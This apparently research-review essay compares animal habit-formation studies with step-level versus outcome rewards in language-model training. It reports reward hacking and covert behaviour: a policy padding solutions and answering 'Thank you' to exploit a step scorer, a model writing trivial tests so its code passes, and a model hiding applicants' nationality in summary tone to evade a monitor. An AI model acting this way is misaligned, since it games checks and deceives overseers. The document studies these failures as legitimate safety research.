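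Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues produced both habits and goal-directed behaviour on interval schedules in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025). Their rats alternated between two levers that delivered different foods. Food became available every 15 seconds on average for one group and every 90 seconds for the other. After 15 sessions, the experimenters made the rats averse to one food. The rarely rewarded group then pressed less for that food, but the frequently rewarded group did not.

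The frequently rewarded rats had also received about 1,400 rewards, compared with 470 for the others. When Hu and colleagues reversed these totals in another experiment, both groups responded less once the reward was devalued. Habit therefore appeared only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward makes both goal-directed and habitual control develop faster.

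Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, cast doubt on how researchers interpret the devaluation test. They trained mice on ratio or interval schedules that required about the same number of presses per reward. Each mouse then had two unrewarded tests, one after free access to the sucrose it had worked for and one after free access to ordinary chow. The mice pressed less in the second test than in the first, and the order of the tests explained this drop better than the food did. The mice had apparently learned that the lever no longer produced sucrose. The type of schedule made no difference to the drop. Training lasted only a week after the mice had learned to press, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier work, but it shows that a drop in pressing need not reflect the value of the food.

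Ratio schedules can produce habits too. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever entered the box, and five presses earned the reward. After one session, the rats still responded to devaluation. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* used the same procedure and reports that rats quickly develop automated pressing that is relatively insensitive to devaluation. A clear cue at the start of each trial may therefore outweigh the effect of the ratio schedule.

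### Schedules in model training

Step rewards and final-answer rewards both resemble ratio schedules, because neither depends on elapsed time. The model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 and solves 46.9% of its four-step problems has the same chance of earning the answer reward on every attempt, no matter how long ago it last succeeded. Its chance of earning a step-correctness reward on any step that follows correct steps also stays at 0.8. To create an interval schedule, a developer would have to withhold all reward for, say, an hour and then reward the next right answer. Neither answer checking nor step scoring does this, so the difference between ratio and interval schedules doesn't predict more habit under either kind of reward.

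Step rewards can resemble a ratio schedule more than final-answer rewards do, because a policy can earn more by writing more steps, as the one that Gao and colleagues trained did. If all steps score the same, this works only when the developer adds up the scores instead of taking their mean or minimum. Two ways of combining step scores can therefore differ in payoff as ratio and interval schedules do.

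GRPO weakens the link between success and credit for both kinds of reward, because it compares each solution with others to the same problem. When four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets +1 credit. When six are correct, each gets only about +0.58, so the total credit for correct solutions falls from 4 to about 3.5 even though the policy has done better. This is a little like an interval schedule, where extra effort brings hardly any extra food.

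A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a policy has no real counterpart to a rat's rate of responding. The rate-correlation theory depends on changes in the pace a rat sets for itself, whereas the training program determines how many solutions a policy writes.

The findings on cues and reward frequency are easier to apply to models. Every attempt in training begins with a problem, much as each of the rats' trials began with a lever, which should encourage habits under both kinds of reward. Step rewards are also more frequent, up to four per solution in the example instead of one. If the pattern Hu and colleagues found applied to models, step rewards might produce more habit after long training. But they studied rats on interval schedules, and the total number of rewards mattered as well as the frequency.

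### Delay between an action and its reward

In 2019, Urcelay and Jonkman tested whether delaying rewards makes rats' behaviour habitual. Rats pressed levers in two settings, one where a press produced food immediately and one where the food came 20 seconds later. The experimenters then let the rats eat their fill of one food and tested them without reward. The rats pressed less for the food they had just eaten if it had always come immediately, but not if it had come after the delay.

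The rats had apparently linked the delayed food to the setting rather than the lever. When the experimenters weakened this link by putting rats in the setting without food, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again.

Perez and Urcelay, in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, looked for the same effect in 290 people across three experiments. The participants played stockbrokers who pressed two keys to buy shares in two fictitious companies. In one city, a message confirmed each purchase immediately, and in another it appeared after five seconds. They then learned that one company had crashed while the other was doing better, and they continued trading without messages.

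With the three experiments combined, people in the city with immediate messages bought more of the improved company than of the crashed one, while there was no reliable difference in the city with delayed messages. The evidence is modest. In the planned analysis, delay had no significant effect on sensitivity to value in any single experiment, even the largest one (198 people), which Perez and Urcelay had designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The combined result was significant (p = 0.018) but small. In an exploratory analysis that allowed for differences between people, the effect appeared in two of the three experiments.

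Delay also made people less likely to know which key bought which company's shares. When asked, they scored an average of 1.24 out of 2 for the city with immediate messages and 0.96 for the city with delayed messages. So some of those who kept buying the crashed company's shares may have been confused rather than acting from habit, especially since they could press both keys before a message arrived. But people's scores did not predict how strongly they reacted to the crash, so the cause remains unclear.

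Taken literally, these findings imply that final-answer reward produces more habit than step reward does. In the milk problem, a final-answer reward comes only after the model has written three more lines following the first, whereas a step reward can come right after the first line. People in AI safety usually expect the opposite, that rewarding results will teach a model to pursue them.

An undiscounted policy-gradient method credits every token equally for an answer reward, and the reward would have the same effect if it arrived a week later. Delay therefore doesn't affect the policy as it affects a rat, although the prediction assumes it does. Step rewards also often arrive as late as answer rewards. For example, GRPO's version for process rewards can't assign credit to any step until it has the scores for the whole group of solutions.

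Delay matters if the algorithm discounts later rewards, as the milestone method does. With a discount of 1% per token, a token written 1,000 tokens before the answer gets almost no credit for it.

Delay can also matter if the algorithm learns a value function, which estimates the expected reward from each point in a solution. Some algorithms train each estimate partly on the one that follows. Information about the final reward then spreads backwards gradually, so early steps may need more training than steps near the end before they receive accurate credit.

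Discounting explains only part of what happened to the stockbrokers. As Perez and Urcelay explain, discounting makes a delayed reward less valuable but leaves the link between action and outcome intact. If delay did nothing else, people should have known the keys equally well in both cities. Perez and Urcelay propose that delay weakens the link itself.

Rate-correlation theory explains the effect of delayed food by a drop in the correlation between how often the animal presses and how often food arrives. Perez and Dickinson's simulations measure these rates in 20-second samples. If food arrives 16 seconds after a press, only presses in the first four seconds of a sample fall in the same sample as their food, which lowers the correlation.

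In a language model, later steps can lower the correlation without any delay. In the four-step example, getting the first step right has a correlation of 0.37 with getting the answer right. The correlation for the fourth step is 0.94 if the first three are correct. If a perfect checker rewards each step separately, the correlation between each step's correctness and its reward is 1. In a 20-step solution, the correlation between getting the first step right and getting the answer right is only 0.02.

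These are correlations across many attempts, while the theory describes what an animal experiences over a few minutes. A training algorithm can also average over thousands of solutions and detect links that a rat would miss. But if the theory does extend to models, any habits that final-answer reward creates should be strongest in the early steps of long solutions.

### Rewards that come without the action

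The correlation also falls when rewards arrive without the action. Perez and Urcelay describe an experiment by Crimmins and colleagues in which rats could make two different responses on one lever, each earning a different food. The experimenters then made one food equally likely whether or not the rats made the response that earned it. The rats made that response less often, and devaluing its food affected it less than devaluing the other food affected the other response.

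The variable clearly applies to training too, because a policy can earn reward without taking a correct step. In the four-step example, the model has a 0.1 chance of a right answer after an error. If the questions were multiple choice with four options, guessing would raise that chance to 0.25, and the contingency of the first step under answer reward would fall from 0.461 to 0.384. Step scores can also reward a policy without a correct step, as the PRM that Gao and colleagues used did when it rewarded empty lines.

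Which reward depends more on good steps varies with the task and the step scorer. The final-answer reward would depend more on them when answers are hard to guess and the scorer is inaccurate, while the step-level reward would when answers are easy to guess and the scorer is accurate.

### Signals before the reward

A step score might work like a signal between a step and the final reward. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues studied such signals in a computer game. In the first experiment, 81 students pressed the space bar to shoot at alien mushrooms, and an explosion followed two or six seconds later. In half of the conditions, the sky turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after the press.

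The students pressed less with the signal than without it when the explosion came after two seconds, but more when it came after six. The signal also made them more confident that their presses caused the explosions when the delay was six seconds, but had no effect on their confidence when it was two. In a later experiment where the explosion closely followed the press, a more intense signal reduced pressing further. Alcalá and colleagues conclude that a signal competes with an action when the outcome follows closely, but helps people connect the action with the outcome when the delay is longer.

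If this applied to step scores, they would help a policy connect early steps with the answer in long solutions and interfere in short ones. But the students could see the sky change, while a policy doesn't see its step scores, which affect it only through the update after it has finished writing. The grey sky also had no value of its own, so the students had no reason to act for its sake. Because a step score is part of the reward, a policy could plausibly come to write steps for the sake of the scores.

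Tool results are a closer match, since an agent reads them before it acts again. For example, if an agent edits a program and a test passes several actions before the task is complete, the agent sees a sign of progress between the edit and the final reward. But the game measured only how much people pressed and what they believed about cause and effect, not whether signals make behaviour habitual.

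### Sequences that run as a single action

An animal may act in different units of behaviour from those that earn a reward. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose that practice joins separate actions into a sequence, which an animal then chooses and carries out as a whole. The animal considers only the result of the whole sequence, so it does not notice when something inside the sequence loses its value. On this view, an apparent habit can be part of a larger action that is still goal-directed. Dezfouli and colleagues mention a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons for a reward and continued to the end even when the reward arrived halfway through.

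One experiment tested for action sequences in 15 people who played a game with two choices in each round. Each first choice usually led to a particular slot machine, but about 30% of the time it led to the other one. The players then chose one of the machine's two arms. After a win, players who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even if they were now at the other machine. Players who changed their first choice did not show this tendency, so the repetition was not simply a preference for the arm that had paid. Some players seem to have selected both moves at the start of the round.

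The players' first choices still responded to changes in what the machines were worth. The same person can therefore both plan and follow fixed sequences in the same task.

If a language model runs a familiar solution as one sequence, its choice of that solution might still depend on the value of the answer. Making the answer worthless could then change which solution it starts, while making an intermediate step worthless would change nothing. Rewarding each step might keep the steps separate, but training does not guarantee this, because the model can learn to write four rewarded steps in a fixed order. Rewarding only the final answer does not require a fixed sequence either. A language model can use everything it has written so far when it writes the next line, so it can depart from the sequence at any point.

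Smooth performance is not evidence of habit. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on an action sequence for 20 or 60 days. The two groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance. However, devaluation had different effects in the two groups on how quickly the rats started and finished the sequence, so longer training had changed something that the overall measure missed. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* also reports no evidence of habit in rats that learned a sequence of five different responses, even though half of them practised twice a day.

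In people, greater fluency may even go with weaker habits. *Two facets of automaticity* reports that people whose movements had become more automatic responded less habitually in a devaluation test, and a preregistered confirmatory experiment gave the same result.

This matters when researchers interpret why a model's outputs become more alike, as the openings did in Sullivan and Koller's experiment. The model may have acquired a habit, or it may have settled on an opening because that opening works.

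### Practice without habits in people

Long practice is a standard way to create habits in rats. De Wit and colleagues made five failed attempts to do the same in people. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with six practice trials for one group and 99 for the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. If longer practice had created a stronger habit, the 99-trial group should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist more than the six-trial group, but it did not.

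Two other attempts repeated the only published experiment that had succeeded, in which people who practised for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who practised for one. The original experiment had 31 participants. De Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 per group in each of their own experiments and still found no effect of practice.

Ninety-nine trials are few compared with reinforcement learning, in which a policy may write many thousands of solutions. But it isn't clear whether a policy's practice should be counted in updates, solutions or encounters with similar problems. If researchers keep all three equal, they have no reason to expect practice to produce more habit under one kind of reward than the other. If they train one policy for longer, they could mistake an effect of practice for an effect of the reward.

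The table rates how well each variable corresponds to something in model training.

| Variable | Finding in animals or people | Counterpart in training | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio or interval schedule | Ratio-trained rats are more often goal-directed, with exceptions | Both step and answer rewards depend on responses, not elapsed time | Weak. A policy does not set its own pace |
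| Frequency and number of rewards | Rats on interval schedules formed habits when rewards were both frequent and numerous | Step rewards are more frequent | Weak. The finding comes from interval schedules |
| Cue at the start of a trial | Pressing quickly becomes less sensitive to devaluation | The problem that begins each attempt | Moderate, and the same for both kinds of reward |
| Delay | Rats, and less clearly people, respond less to changes in value | Distance between a step and its reward | None without discounting or a learned value function, and weak with either |
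| Reward without the action | Rats respond less, and devaluation has less effect | Lucky answers and scores for empty steps | Strong, because contingency has the same definition in both cases |
| Signal before the outcome | People respond less at short delays and more at long ones | Tool results that the model reads | Moderate for tool results, weak for step scores |
| Sequence of actions | People sometimes choose two moves at once | A familiar solution written as a whole | Uncertain. A model can revise its course at every line |
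| Amount of practice | Long practice often creates habits in rats, but five attempts failed in people | Number of updates, solutions or similar problems | Weak. It is unclear which of these to count |

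## Judging whether step-level reward makes a model less goal-directed

It is unclear from animal experiments how step rewards would affect a model, so people who expect these rewards to make it less goal-directed rely on arguments about what training reinforces. These arguments have the same conclusion but require the training to meet different conditions.

### Why step rewards might restrain a model

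Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made one version of the case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written in 2022 for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They begin by arguing that long-term objectives, such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, are hard to specify, so developers train on measures of whether things seem good instead. A capable enough system will raise those measures by whatever means is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

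Ought instead proposes dividing a task into parts that people understand and judging each part by whether it is the right thing to do. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or cover the wrong population, and summarise the rest. These checks let the user trust the summary without waiting to see whether the iron works. The system has no outcome measure to game if nobody scores the result.

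A system can still game the step scores. When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on a process reward model alone, it learned to answer "Thank you." Ought's argument also depends on limiting how much unseen computation happens inside each part. Ought expects constant pressure to abandon the method, because developers can almost always improve a metric by training all the parts together on the final result, which makes the parts lose their separate meanings.

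Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, proposed a version in 2022 that needs no limit on unseen computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reconstructed it in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The model may think for five hours in ways nobody can follow, provided it cannot reach the internet or talk to people meanwhile. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. People audit some proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit score updates only the thinking since the previous step.

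The reasoning is the same as in Uesato and colleagues' example of an assistant that nudges its users. No score depends on what happened after the email was sent, so training cannot reinforce manipulation for its effects and make it more aggressive over many rounds.

The argument that step-level reward makes a model less goal-directed holds only if each step is judged before its consequences occur and earns no credit from the scores of later steps. A developer can score every step without meeting either condition.

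### Training with a horizon of one step

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and looks for the action that maximises

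rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Each action is credited only with the reward for its own step, and any foresight comes from the overseer.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score, which depended on the share of tests passed.

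Suppose, for example, that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with the thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.09 in both cases.

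Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the results matched this reasoning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but said an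 otherwise identical English woman's margin needed "careful consideration". When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, this model's decisions got much worse. The MONA model's decisions did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with the first model is better evidence that a long credit horizon can coordinate two steps than that the monitor caused the concealment. They describe the model as evading a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. But when they once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentions earned reward, the model still hid the nationality in the tone. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

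The third experiment used a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can earn double by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Only agents with horizons longer than one step learned this trick. When the experimenters added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

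Both methods in these comparisons used the same step scores and differed only in how far back they credited each score, so scoring steps was not enough to prevent the exploits. GRPO's process version and the minimum-form credit of Cheng and colleagues also let later scores affect earlier steps, so Karnofsky's argument does not cover them. It could cover the PRM training of Uesato and colleagues, in which later scores did not affect earlier steps.

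The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues kept the horizon at one step but scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out several automatic step-labelling methods, including *Math-Shepherd*. The same objection applies to a progress reward estimated from continuations.

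The evidence for MONA has clear limits. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the programming experiment began with a prompt telling the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. In a fourth environment, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. But the agents explored collusion and then settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

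MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take one step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The policy still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, such as the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems.

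The most telling result about goals is a theorem by Farquhar and colleagues. If the approval for an action equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect after it, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the whole task. A policy trained one step at a time can therefore act exactly like one trained for the distant result. A blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accordingly describes the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. MONA changes which plans training reinforces, but its experiments did not measure whether the resulting policies pursued any goal. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a policy could still carry out a long exploit for reasons that did not come from this training.

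### Unseen thinking within a step

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's scheme would keep training from gradually reinforcing manipulation in the real world, but he denies that it would produce a model without long-term goals.

Byrnes gives the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use. The model thinks, prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", then thinks again and prints another step. The printed steps look like a process, but each is the outcome of thinking that nobody inspected. If the score depends on the printed step, training rewards whatever thinking leads to a good one, including choosing subgoals, planning ahead, inventing strategies and working out how the auditor will react. He therefore calls the label "process-based" almost a shell game.

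How much this matters depends on the size of the step. Byrnes worries only if a lot of thinking happens between scores, and he admits he cannot say how much is too much. In the milk problem, each scored line involves one subtraction or addition, which leaves little room for a plan. But an agent may reason for several pages before each tool call. If developers score the tool calls and keep graders away from the reasoning, as OpenAI says it does, the reward for each call works as an outcome reward for the pages of reasoning before it.

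Means-end reasoning inside a step could still serve a goal that ends with the step. Byrnes argues separately that a model may develop goals that extend beyond it. An auditor approves steps partly because of what they are likely to achieve, so a model can predict approval better if it forms expectations about the future. Those expectations correlate with the reward, so the model may come to pursue certain futures as ends in themselves.

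Byrnes grants that training would remove such a preference as soon as it lowered the model's reward, but points out that it usually doesn't. Suppose a model faces 100 choices between two steps, and the overseer prefers the step that helps the project in 95 of them. A model that chooses steps only for approval gets 100 approvals, and one that chooses steps to help the project gets 95. Training favours the first model, but only because of the five cases where the overseer is wrong. With a perfect overseer, both models would get 100 approvals and training would favour neither. More accurate approval would therefore weaken the pressure against long-term preferences.

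Byrnes fears that the two kinds of model would behave differently only in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable model could do serious damage before anyone corrected it. In a reply that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from directly reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Karnofsky also suggests that unintended goals that only correlate with reward may be a smaller problem under process supervision than under outcome supervision. Byrnes accepts that outcome supervision may be worse in this way, but says that would not make process supervision safe.

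Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree about probabilities, and neither offers measurements. Both could be right, because they apply different standards. Karnofsky's argument holds if step-level training is safer than the alternative, while Byrnes wants a strong reason to believe that a model will not be dangerous.

Byrnes feels more strongly about a second objection, that a model trained this way could not do much. Its only goal would be for its next step to look good in an audit, so it would propose a useful step only if the auditor could recognise it as useful. Suppose a model is designing an aeroplane and the best next step is to email a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its bolts. To reward this email over a thousand similar ones, the auditor would need nearly as much knowledge of the design as the model has.

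Requests for information are even harder to audit. If the model proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether it is really unsure. Training would reward requests that seem likely to resolve the model's confusion, even if they don't.

The theory in *MONA* partly answers this objection. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. The programming results also show that a short horizon can improve real performance when the rewarded outcome is easy to fake. But the theorem assumes an overseer who can value every step accurately. Byrnes's objection is that nobody could do this on a long project, and two-step tasks do not test whether he is right.

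Byrnes also limits his argument. He assumes that future AI will resemble the human brain, with one component that learns to predict rewards, another that chooses actions, and a world model for planning. He calls this actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and advises readers who expect something more like present language models to form their own opinions. If a system learned almost entirely by imitating human text, with very little reinforcement learning, he would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism, because the system would plan only in typically human ways and for typically human ends. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models fit neither description well. They begin by imitating text but learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of either view applies to them.

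### Two theories of how habits form

These arguments concern long-term goals. They do not show whether step rewards produce habits, because a policy without long-term goals could still be goal-directed about getting its next step approved. Theories of how habits form are more directly relevant to that question, and the two main ones differ on the role of reward.

Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) identifies habit with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns how good actions are without representing what they lead to. Suppose a rat must press a lever and then enter a food tray. It can evaluate the press by searching forward, predicting that a press delivers food and that entering the tray obtains it, or by recalling a stored number, such as 1, for how much reward usually follows a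 press. If the experimenter makes the food repulsive, the forward search immediately gives a value of 0. The stored number is still 1 because it carries no information about which outcome produced it, so a rat relying on it keeps pressing.

In their theory, the rat relies on whichever method is more certain. Forward search uses experience more efficiently, so it is more certain early in training. But each step of the search adds error, and after long practice the stored value becomes more reliable for actions far from the reward. In their simulations, the lever press therefore became habitual after long training, while entering the tray stayed goal-directed. The rat data they cite show the same pattern, though the evidence about the tray was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

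Applied to a language model, this theory gives little support to the idea that step rewards weaken goal pursuit. Under final-answer reward, the first line of a long solution is the most likely to become a habit, because it is far from the reward and takes the most search to evaluate. A step reward follows every line, which should keep each line sensitive to the value of approval, although the model's goal would then be approval instead of the right answer. This prediction agrees with the delay experiments and has the same weakness, since policy-gradient methods don't necessarily make it harder to assign credit to distant steps.

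Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, object to equating habits with model-free learning. Traditionally, a habit is a response that a stimulus triggers directly, without any estimate of the response's value. In their model, an action becomes stronger simply because the animal has recently performed it. In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace this view to early psychologists who thought repetition forms habits whether or not reward follows.

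A simple rule of this kind gives each action a strength H between 0 and 1 and updates it whenever the animal performs the action:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

If H starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, ten repetitions raise H to 0.83. The rule has no reward term, so the result is the same whether the action earned ten pellets or none.

Other papers disagree about how closely the two theories match. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* emphasises that in both theories, behaviour reflects the past more than current goals. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning cannot represent habits properly, because the value of outcomes drives it entirely, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. Some evidence also suggests that repetition alone affects human behaviour. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making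 task* describes a tendency to repeat earlier choices that does not depend directly on past rewards and that reduces goal-directed control as the repetitions accumulate. The role of this tendency in habit formation is still a conjecture.

The repetition theory has a surprisingly close counterpart in the mathematics of training. Suppose a policy chooses the next step by giving each option a score and converting the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax formula. If π is the probability of the chosen step, the push on that step's score is proportional to

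imitation: 1 − π

policy gradient: (R − b)(1 − π)

The imitation push has the same form as the habit rule. If the policy already writes an approved step with probability 0.8, another example adds a push of 0.2, regardless of what the step achieves. Reward affects training only through the selection of examples.

A policy gradient scales each update by how much better a solution did than usual, so repeating a solution doesn't strengthen it unless it earns more reward than usual. With GRPO, once all eight sampled solutions to a problem are right, each gets zero credit, and further practice on that problem strengthens nothing. In overtraining experiments, rats' lever pressing tends to become habitual while they keep earning food for an action they have already mastered, a stage that final-answer training with GRPO largely lacks.

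If repetition creates habits, imitating approved steps should produce more of them than reinforcement learning on final answers. But the difference would come from imitation rather than from step-level reward. A policy can also imitate whole solutions with correct answers, as some of the policies that Uesato and colleagues trained did. Their policies trained using step scores learned by imitation too, so the theory gives no reason to expect more habit in one group than in the other after equal practice.

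### Planning in a network trained without a model

The algorithms that train reasoning models are usually model-free. Even if habit is equated with model-free learning, this doesn't show that the resulting policies are habitual whatever the reward, because "model-free" describes how the algorithm updates the network, not what the network computes when it acts.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The network had learned from 250 million moves by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

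Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses them to guide what it does. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when using the network's activity than when using the visible board alone. Their combined predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

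As the network computed, these routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes switched when the first route was blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from this wait at about the time the routes became readable.

To find out whether the routes guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan, and counted how often the agent solved the puzzle that way. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers.

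| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Random control | Agent pushes box along long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The planned changes worked better than the random controls in every layer, though the controls varied widely. This is strong evidence that the network's internal routes help determine its moves. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better plan replaces a poor one.

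One such network refutes the shortcut, but it does not show that language models plan. The Sokoban network is well suited to finding routes because it repeats its computation several times before each move and its layers preserve the layout of the grid. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

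Planning also differs from goal-directed action as psychologists define it. The Sokoban agent adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, so its behaviour followed changes in what its moves would achieve. But nobody tested whether it would stop pushing boxes onto targets if that outcome lost its value. A network could search skilfully for a way to reach a fixed result and still fail such a devaluation test, because it kept searching after the result had lost its value.

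### The reward and the policy's goal

The arguments so far treat whatever earns reward as the natural candidate for a policy's goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A policy-gradient algorithm uses the reward to set how strongly it reinforces the computations that produced an action. The policy need not observe or represent the reward. Its goal, if it develops one, depends on which computations were active when reward arrived.

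Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose to receive the reward without the pizza. He argues that reinforcement learning does not produce such agents by default. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, so it does not contradict what Byrnes says about systems that learn to predict reward and use those predictions to plan.

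If Turner is right, training a model with reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward, but it could still produce a model that does. A policy that can work out how it will be scored may earn more reward by doing so, and training would then reinforce that computation. Gao and colleagues' policy received reward for padded solutions that didn't complete the task. A reward optimizer would behave much like this, but a habit of writing easy lines would have produced the same solutions.

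The argument applies equally to final-answer and step-level rewards. A policy rewarded for the answer "616" might come to pursue true answers, answers that the checker accepts, or nothing beyond writing the usual next line. A policy rewarded for each line of the milk problem might come to pursue valid reasoning, the grader's approval, or the right answer, which valid lines usually lead to. MONA's experiments support the claim that shortening the credit horizon removes one reason for training to favour long-term strategies, but a shorter horizon does not determine which of these goals, if any, the policy acquires.

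## Testing a trained model for habits and goals

An experimenter can test which goal, if any, a policy is pursuing by making each candidate goal worthless and checking whether the policy's behavior changes. Most current measures of goal pursuit in language models instead test how well a model keeps to a goal given in its prompt.

### What current measures capture

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal:

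goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model tries to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has some error. Suppose two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, the model's towers reach 16 cm, and its measuring skill, tested separately, would allow 17 cm. The model would then score 0.5. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements.

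The score separates effort from ability. This matters because a model may fail consistently for lack of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. But a model would also earn a perfect score by following a habit that happened to suit the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another of their measures, which counts how many measurements a model takes. A model can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may reflect habit instead of deliberate effort.

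In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents drift away from a goal. In one version of their simulated investment firm, an agent had to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but first had to pursue profit for a while. An agent that would normally put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies, but put in only 60% after the profit phase, had a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree, and longer profit phases led to more drift. Drift was also correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the conversation.

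An agent's repeated purchases within a single conversation don't show how a reward scheme changed the model's parameters. They look habitual, but the pattern formed during that conversation.

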